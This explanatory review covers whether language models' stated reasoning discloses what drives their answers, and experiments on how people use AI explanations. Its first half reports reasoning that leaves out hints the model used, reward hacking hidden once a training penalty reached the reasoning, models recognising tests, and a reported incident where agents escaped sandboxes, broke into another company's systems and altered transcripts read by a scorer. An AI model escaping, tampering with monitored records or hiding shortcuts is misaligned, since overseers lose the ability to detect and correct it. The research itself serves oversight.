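Researchers cannot read the calculation directly, so they plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. Suppose a bank's language model recommends approving an application. A researcher adds a line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, changes nothing else, and the model now recommends refusing. The manager's remark must have made the difference, provided the researcher has switched off the random variation in the model's answers. If the stated reasoning cites only the applicant's debts, which were in the file both times, it has left out the deciding factor. The usual measure is

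disclosure rate = texts that mention the hint ÷ answers that switched to the hint

Answers that did not switch are left out, because the reasoning had no need to mention a hint that changed nothing.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models' stated reasoning mentions the cues that influence their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they either suggested an answer and attributed it to an expert, or gave the model worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These cues systematically shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the stated reasoning did not mention them.

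In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried the test on reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily a candid one. Rewarding correct answers in training raised disclosure a little and then stopped helping. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for more reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models stated that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

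Young then ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic exam and 198 on graduate-level science. It answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. The hints were an opinion about the answer, a visual pattern marking the right option, an answer in the question's hidden data, an answer exposed by grading code, an appeal to consistency, and information the model should not have had. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, in about 29% of the runs that included one.

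Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so a hospital cannot assume that a larger model will disclose more. Models disclosed appeals to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by other people's opinions (53.9%). The low rate for opinions is worrying because people who question a model in a bank or clinic often reveal their own views.

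The type of hint can greatly change the result. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If the researchers had tested only one type, they would have concluded that the model acknowledges hints almost always or almost never.

The results also depend on the scoring method. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint or merely repeats it. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of opinions, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

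Many reasoning models write out long reasoning and then a short answer for the user. Young searched both for words associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, since they also count texts that mention a hint only to dismiss it, but the gap is large. An overseer who sees only the answer is therefore reading the less informative text. Even the written reasoning may come after the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studies the same gap, cites an experiment in which researchers read models' internal numbers and found that the models had sometimes settled on an answer early and kept writing steps towards it.

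### Whether an incomplete account is a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can fail a hint test for leaving something out, even if what it says is accurate. A doctor who attributes a pneumonia diagnosis to fever and sounds in the left lung may not mention that a colleague suggested it first, but those signs may still have been part of the reason. A network's calculation is spread over billions of numbers, so an explanation short enough to read has to omit most of it.

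They first ran the standard test on three fairly small models and got the usual result: in at least 80% of the switched answers, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then put these apparently unfaithful texts through two other tests. The first replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the model had been using the text. In many combinations of model, task and hint, more than 20% of the texts passed, and in one combination 60% did. The second trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and again checked whether the answer changed. For one model, at least half of the texts that they could test this way passed. Another model did better on the first test and worse on the second, so tests of stated reasoning can disagree, just as tests of feature attributions do.

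Their next experiment asked whether a model that omits a hint would mention it if it had more chances. They generated 128 texts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one text in a batch of k would disclose the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts that led to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. The final figure is the average over the questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% with batches of 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in hidden data or visual patterns, larger batches made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that omissions of the professor's opinion look like compression, because the model could mention the professor but often did not.

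That is reasonable as a description of the model, but it gives little reassurance to an overseer, who normally sees only one text. A batch of 16 texts can have a 90% chance of containing a disclosure even if each text has only a 13% chance.

They also estimated how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning, and found that some of it does even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. In the loan case, the manager's remark might lead the model to write more about the applicant's debts, which might then lead to the refusal. The officer would not learn about the remark but could still judge whether the debts justify a refusal. An overseer can therefore check an argument using an incomplete text, but often also needs to find out whether something improper influenced the decision, and an incomplete text is not enough for that.

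### Using the text as a warning

The case for relying on stated reasoning is strongest for long tasks. Most language models do a fixed amount of calculation for each word they write. That is enough to pick up a hint in a multiple-choice question, but not to complete a task with many steps that each depend on the last, so the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a monitor can work with text that does not exactly match the internal calculation, as long as the text tends to show signs of trouble when the model is misbehaving.

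An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for this. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) were running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI when they escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the monitor it now runs on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it concerns harmful conduct over a long task, which exam questions do not test.

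Investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had to rely mainly on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had believed that a scorer would read these transcripts and had looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. A monitor is therefore less dependable when the model has a reason to change what the monitor reads, and training can accidentally give it one.

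### A penalty that reached the explanation

Google found an example of this in its own training. Developers commonly penalise a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through an unintended shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small, and the model never became part of a product.

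During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table shows what these figures imply if the model began with 100 hacks and the number of hacks also rose by 26%.

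| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Training does not favour giving it up, because a model that only omits it from the text also avoids the penalty and keeps the reward the shortcut brings. In this run, hacks that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run at Google where the reasoning was hidden, mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although Google was analysing existing runs, not a designed experiment.

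The episode is a strong argument against training on the explanation itself. The text is evidence about the model as long as nobody has rewarded the model for making it look good. After such training, an improvement in the text may mean better conduct or better concealment, and readers cannot tell which from the text. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

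Rewarding models for disclosure is gentler but has a similar flaw. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to mention hints may only make them good at mentioning hints, whether or not their reasoning reflects what led to the answer. An explanation that listed every remark in the file as a possible influence would get a perfect score without telling the loan officer which remarks affected the answer.

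Some models can already adjust their reasoning text on demand. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

### Models that write less of it down

Monitoring also depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and this is changing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

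New designs may add to the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Such designs let a model pass its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a word, so it can do more steps without putting them into text. This weakens the main reason to expect a long task to leave a readable record.

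### Translating internal activity into text

If the text a model writes becomes less informative, researchers can instead examine its activations, the numbers inside the model at a given moment. Some newer tools from mechanistic interpretability describe in words what these activations represent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool of this type, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a list of activations and describes it in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and estimates the original list from it. They train both copies together to reduce the difference between the estimate and the original. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy cannot recover it, so the first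 learns to write more informative descriptions.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code, or the first could add plausible details that don't harm the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried, and that they could reveal, for example, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context.

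They also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some of the tool's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its written reasoning did not mention this, and other methods supported the finding. This is useful to an auditor because a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in actual use. The best evidence comes from models that the researchers had trained to misbehave, so they knew what an investigator should find. AI agents with the tool identified the fault more often than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

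Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out single concepts instead of writing sentences. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers, before the model has written anything. It relies on a table of how much each later number in the network changes when an earlier one changes slightly, averaged over many places in many texts. Some of those places give very noisy results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that sorts the activations into groups, largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. It finds the intermediate concepts more reliably than the original, though they describe the result as preliminary. Without the filtering, a user of the original tool would have seen some words unrelated to the model's reasoning.

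In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year, partly because of these tools. Lindsey says the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs on its deployed models. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

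Lindsey's assessment carries some weight because it comes from people who have reason to favor their own tools. It also creates a problem for overseers outside the company, because reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet does not have. Even the investigators at OpenAI could not read them. Henry notes that METR was unable to query the main model involved in the break-in, and that its 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

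### What an overseer can infer from silence

An admission of influence in a model's stated reasoning is worth acting on, but the absence of one is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a loan officer reviews the model's reasoning for 100 refusals, 10 of which were caused by the branch manager's remark. The model discloses such remarks 40% of the time, roughly the lowest rate in Young's study, and never mentions them when they made no difference. It will then admit the influence in four cases, leaving six refusals caused by the remark among the other 96. When the reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the chance that it caused the refusal therefore falls only from 10% to about 6%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, the chance would fall to about 1%.

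However, the loan officer does not know the rate. Most published rates come from exam questions with a single planted hint and may not hold for loan files. Researchers can also plant only the influences they think of. If the model marks down applicants from one district, a hint test will miss it unless somebody already suspects the district. A model that reports following the manager's wishes also passes the test, even though the refusal may be wrong.

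When the officer can name a possible influence, removing it is a better check than reading the model's reasoning. The officer can delete the manager's remark, run the application again several times, and see whether the recommendation changes. This works whatever the model writes about its reasons. It does not work when an agent has already broken into another company's computers, because nobody can repeat the events, and the transcripts may be most of the evidence. Whoever runs such agents should at least keep a copy of the transcripts that the agents cannot edit.

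## What controlled experiments show about people who are given explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps an overseer only if it leads to better decisions. To test this, researchers give people a task with known answers and randomly assign them to groups. Usually, one group works alone, another sees the AI's output, and a third sees the output with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups is the fairest way to measure the explanation's effect, because the output may help people by itself.

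Researchers score people separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because an overall score can hide an increase in overreliance.

### How researchers measure reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. This percentage depends partly on chance, because someone who guesses at random will match a wrong answer half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a quarter of the time when there are four options. Rates from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable.

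Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a stricter measure called error recovery, which requires a person to reject the AI's wrong answer and also find the right one. On a hard puzzle with eight options, people may see that the AI is wrong and still score nothing.

Neither measure shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A loan officer who agrees with a recommendation to approve may have meant to approve all along. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after people see the AI's advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used two rates of this kind:

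correct switching = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

correct persistence = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

An ideal overseer would score 100% on both switching and persistence. Someone who always followed the AI would also score 100% on switching, but zero on persistence. The drawback of asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice is that those who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from those who have not.

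People can also notice errors that their final answers don't reflect. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts tended to agree less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, and they detected larger errors more often. But they seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the system's, whether it was right or wrong, so their ratings alone would have revealed little about which errors they had spotted.

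### Popular explanations and useful ones

Early experiments mostly measured understanding and trust. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behavior with different explanations, then tested their understanding. People who were told why the system had done something understood it better and trusted it more, while those told why it had not done something else understood it less well. The result supported adding "why" explanations to everyday devices, but people who oversee a system also need to know when not to trust it.

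Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people's opinions of an explanation, or their success at a simpler stand-in task, predict how well they make decisions with an AI's help. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, correctly 75% of the time, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. A careful reader could spot a mistake in either, for instance if the list included bacon but the photograph showed beets.

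In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use such tasks because they are quick and show whether people understand the system. Participants did equally well with both types of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals.

Another 102 people did the real task, judging the fat content themselves. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time if it showed similar meals, but only 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either explanation. Choosing between the displays by asking users which they liked would therefore have favored the one that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

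In this experiment, people were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% when they also saw an explanation of either type. However, only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and the paper does not give their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that one type of explanation was better than the other for catching errors, but not whether either was better than none.

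The researchers also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the stand-in task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have. If so, a designer who asks a few clinicians to talk through a new display may overestimate how much attention it will get on a busy ward.

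People's reports about themselves can also show no difference between groups, whether or not one exists. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78, respectively, on a seven-point scale, and their own estimates of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either. These self-reports don't measure whether the explanations changed how often people accepted wrong advice.

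### More agreement, right or wrong

Many experiments before 2021 found that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that the AI in nearly all of these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and people helped by the AI with 75%, so the AI did better alone than with people making the decisions. Anyone who followed such a system more often would become more accurate, even without understanding it.

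Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Some workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. In one condition, people worked alone. In others, they saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, with or without an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the LSAT questions and highlighting of the supporting words or phrases for the reviews.

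On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they averaged 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The overall result hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and LSAT questions. When people saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they tended to do better if the answer was right and worse if it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants saw it fail and learned to rely on it less. Participants were shown the correct answer after each review, which doesn't happen in every experiment.

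The team also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but they still had to find a better answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, although more people rated the AI's help as useful when they had them. Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of the participants whose comments the team analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanation, but only 5% mentioned using it this way.

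In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of tests on apartment prices with 3,800 people. All participants saw the same estimates from a model, but only some could see how it calculated them. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. People who could see the calculations were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. According to Bansal and colleagues, the average error in one of these tests was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

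This weakens one argument for readable models but not the whole case, because an auditor who studies a model for a week may find a fault that someone estimating a series of prices would miss.

Clinicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations based on the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from models the team had deliberately biased.

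| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to biased advice, and that difference was not statistically significant. Explanations seemed to make matters worse for some crowd workers, but this result does not show the same effect. Still, a hospital could not have relied on the explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

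### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right, so overreliance is not an inevitable human weakness. If understanding an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the explanation and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

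In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. Participants could check the suggestion by following the path and checking whether it crossed a wall, whereas without the highlighting the only way to check was to solve the maze.

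Highlighting reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10, which people could solve easily anyway. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25, but did not find one.

The remaining experiments varied effort and reward. When the explanation described the path in words ("left, up, right..."), people relied on wrong answers more than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. People gave up more of their possible pay for the highlighted path than for the written one, which suggests they recognised that the highlighted path was easier to use.

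These are good reasons to think effort matters. Effort also helps explain Bansal's results, since reviews are easy to judge without help and the LSAT explanations may have been hard to check. But effort can explain almost any disappointing result afterwards. A stronger test would measure how long people take to do a task and to check an explanation, then use the difference to predict the result.

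A path through a maze contains everything a person needs to check the AI's answer, even if the AI found the exit some other way. It is harder to say how often real explanations do the same. A feature attribution for a loan does not, because the officer still has to check the credit file and judge whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values give only a rough idea of what drives a model and may not show whether its output is correct. They also used perfect explanations, which real systems do not always provide.

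This suggests building explanations around what an overseer can check. A program that linked a missed payment to the page of the credit file where it appears would let a loan officer check the name and account number in seconds. This would make it easier to spot a missed payment recorded against the wrong person, though it would not show whether the applicant will repay.

### Committing to an answer first

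Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can take the AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation beside the AI's recommendation.

However, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that participants also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers, and did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. An employer who introduced such a design might therefore face complaints from staff and see the least improvement among those who most needed it.

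A trial published in November 2026 did not find that doctors resist an AI's bad advice better when they commit to a diagnosis first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before listening. The others listened and gave their own answer, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

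All participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. Its accuracy then fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a clue that something was wrong.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block, less than the AI alone would have achieved, and 58% correct in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help overall, and in the last block it seemed to hurt. Participants who answered first were right 52% of the time in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Because there were only two possible classifications, those who answered first agreed with the wrong verdict 48% of the time, even after forming their own view.

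Participants' own first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so they would have done better to keep them. But their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The trial doesn't settle whether cognitive forcing works. Each group had only 24 people, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. The AI also gave verdicts without reasons, so participants who disagreed with it had nothing to examine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, by contrast, had tested whether forcing people to think improves on explanations alone. Still, many hospitals could require doctors to record their own opinion first, and the heart-sound results give little reason to expect this to protect patients from a failing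 program.

### Fluent explanations and conversations

Cohen and colleagues found signs that a language model's fluent explanations can make errors easier to find or wrong answers more persuasive, depending on the task.

One study first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel was missing from a pattern. Students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a few lines written by a language model. They could change their answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose significantly after the explanation. An overseer who became more certain without becoming more accurate might see less reason to ask for a second opinion.

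In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten similar puzzles. In the groups that had an AI, it was wrong on four of the puzzles. Students who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), while those who saw a probability for each possible answer recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

The gap is weak evidence against fluent explanations. The differences among the four groups with AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so some of those who failed to recover from a wrong AI answer may have rejected it and then chosen another wrong one.

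Cohen and colleagues then gave LSAT questions to 80 students, again in groups of 20 and with an AI that was wrong on four questions out of ten. The language model's explanations did best on every measure.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
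| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is one of the few results in which explanations clearly improved on AI-only support, and the students did better than the AI's own 60%. It fits the idea that explanations work when they are easy to check, since a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a visual pattern. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar reason, but the experiments also used different models, so they cannot confirm it. The paper prints identical test results for errors corrected and for overall accuracy, and one of these is probably a copying mistake. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

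The probabilities were less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. An overseer can use a model's probabilities to decide where to focus only if they tend to be lower when the model is likely to be wrong.

People might find mistakes more easily through conversation, because they can ask about whatever puzzles them. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 306 people, who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy using 11 facts about each, such as income and credit history. Everyone answered alone first and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

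The control group saw only the recommendation. Another group could use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the application. Two groups got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat window, and one of these chats also referred to the reasons people had given for their first answer. The last group could type any question to a language model, which ran the explanation programs and put the results into words.

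| Help with the recommendation | Correct switching | Correct persistence | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

When the AI disagreed with people who had begun with the right answer, those given no explanations kept their answer 57% of the time, while those using the language model kept it only 11% of the time. The language model group also took almost three times as long and was no more accurate overall. People switched correctly more often in every group given explanations, but the increase was significant only for the chat with set questions. Everyone had committed to an answer beforehand, but this did not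 stop many of them from giving up a right one.

People who used the language model also understood the AI less well by one measure. When asked which three facts mattered most, they gave answers that matched the Shapley ranking less closely than those of the other groups with explanations. Shapley values are an imperfect standard, but the result does not suggest that conversation improved understanding. The study by He and colleagues suggests, as a possible reason, that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who reported more trust and better understanding tended to over-rely more, though this correlation does not show which caused which.

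The experiment fits the account based on the effort of checking, because none of the explanations made it much easier to find out whether an applicant would repay. The 11% figure is less reliable than the general drop in persistence, because the language model was an addition to the original plan and each person saw only about three wrong recommendations.

### What short experiments leave out

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. Buçinca and colleagues paid five dollars for about ten minutes of judging meals, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The effect of a 50-cent bonus on the maze results suggests that people might check more carefully when a patient or their own job is at risk. But clinicians have less time than crowd workers, and time spent checking keeps other patients waiting. The clinicians in Jabbour's study followed biased advice on written cases even without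 those pressures.

Errors are also much more common in experiments than they should be in a system an organisation has decided to use. Researchers need enough wrong answers to measure, so the AI was wrong on one maze in five and on four puzzles in ten. If a program is wrong once in 200 cases, a caseworker may go for weeks without seeing a mistake and gradually stop looking. An experiment that lasts an hour or less cannot show whether this happens, or whether staff who use a program every day lose the skill to check it.

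Experiments need cases with known answers. Bansal and colleagues used only reviews that were clearly positive or negative, because otherwise they could not have scored the decisions. Caseworkers often handle files on which reasonable colleagues would disagree, and nobody learns for months, if ever, whether the decision was right. In such cases an explanation might help by showing that the question is open, but an accuracy score would not measure that benefit.

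Participants also usually have fewer ways to investigate than people making decisions at work. The doctors in the heart-sound trial could replay a recording but could not examine the patient, order a scan or ask a colleague. At work, a loan officer can telephone the applicant. An explanation that identifies a doubtful record may be much more useful to someone who can follow it up, so experiments may underestimate how useful explanations are for showing people what to check.

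Finally, in nearly all of these experiments people accept or reject one output at a time, but some overseers have to decide whether a whole system should keep running. The heart-sound trial comes closest to testing this. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when asked directly. But they worked alone, and nobody had asked them to record the AI's mistakes. A hospital could compare hundreds of the AI's outputs with later diagnoses and detect the decline even if no doctor had noticed it.

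## What many experiments show when their results are pooled

Experiments on explanations often conflict, and the simplest way to combine them is to count how many found each result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading computer science conferences. About half of the papers that compared trust with and without explanations found that explanations raised it. People usually felt they understood a system better with explanations, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results. Nine papers reported that explanations helped people make decisions with an AI, and three reported no significant benefit. One paper is in both groups because it tested two kinds of explanation and only one helped.

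Counting successful studies gives a study of 20 people as much weight as one of 2,000, and it treats a gain of one percentage point the same as a gain of 20. It also tends to record small studies as failures, because they often miss effects that exist.

### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis estimates the size of the effect in each study and then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Studies measure performance on different scales, so researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

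(average with explanations − average without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. Suppose 20 loan officers see a program's recommendations and decide 70% of applications correctly on average, while 20 others also see explanations and average 73%. If the standard deviation in each group is 10 percentage points, the standardised difference is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

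Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure. Most researchers therefore use Hedges' g, which multiplies it by roughly

1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

where N is the total number of people. For these 40 officers the result falls from 0.30 to 0.29.

Suppose a second study has 200 officers in each group and finds a difference of 0.05. It is ten times as large as the first study, so it gets about ten times the weight, and the pooled effect is (0.29 + 10 × 0.05) ÷ 11 = 0.07. A plain average would be 0.17.

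This calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect. When tasks and participants differ, researchers usually choose a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary from study to study. Small studies then get somewhat more weight than they do here, and the result is an average effect across different situations.

### What explanations add to the AI's answer

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to pool these experiments, and it used nine articles. People performed better overall with explainable AI, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no detectable effect. With so few articles, the analysis could easily have missed a small benefit.

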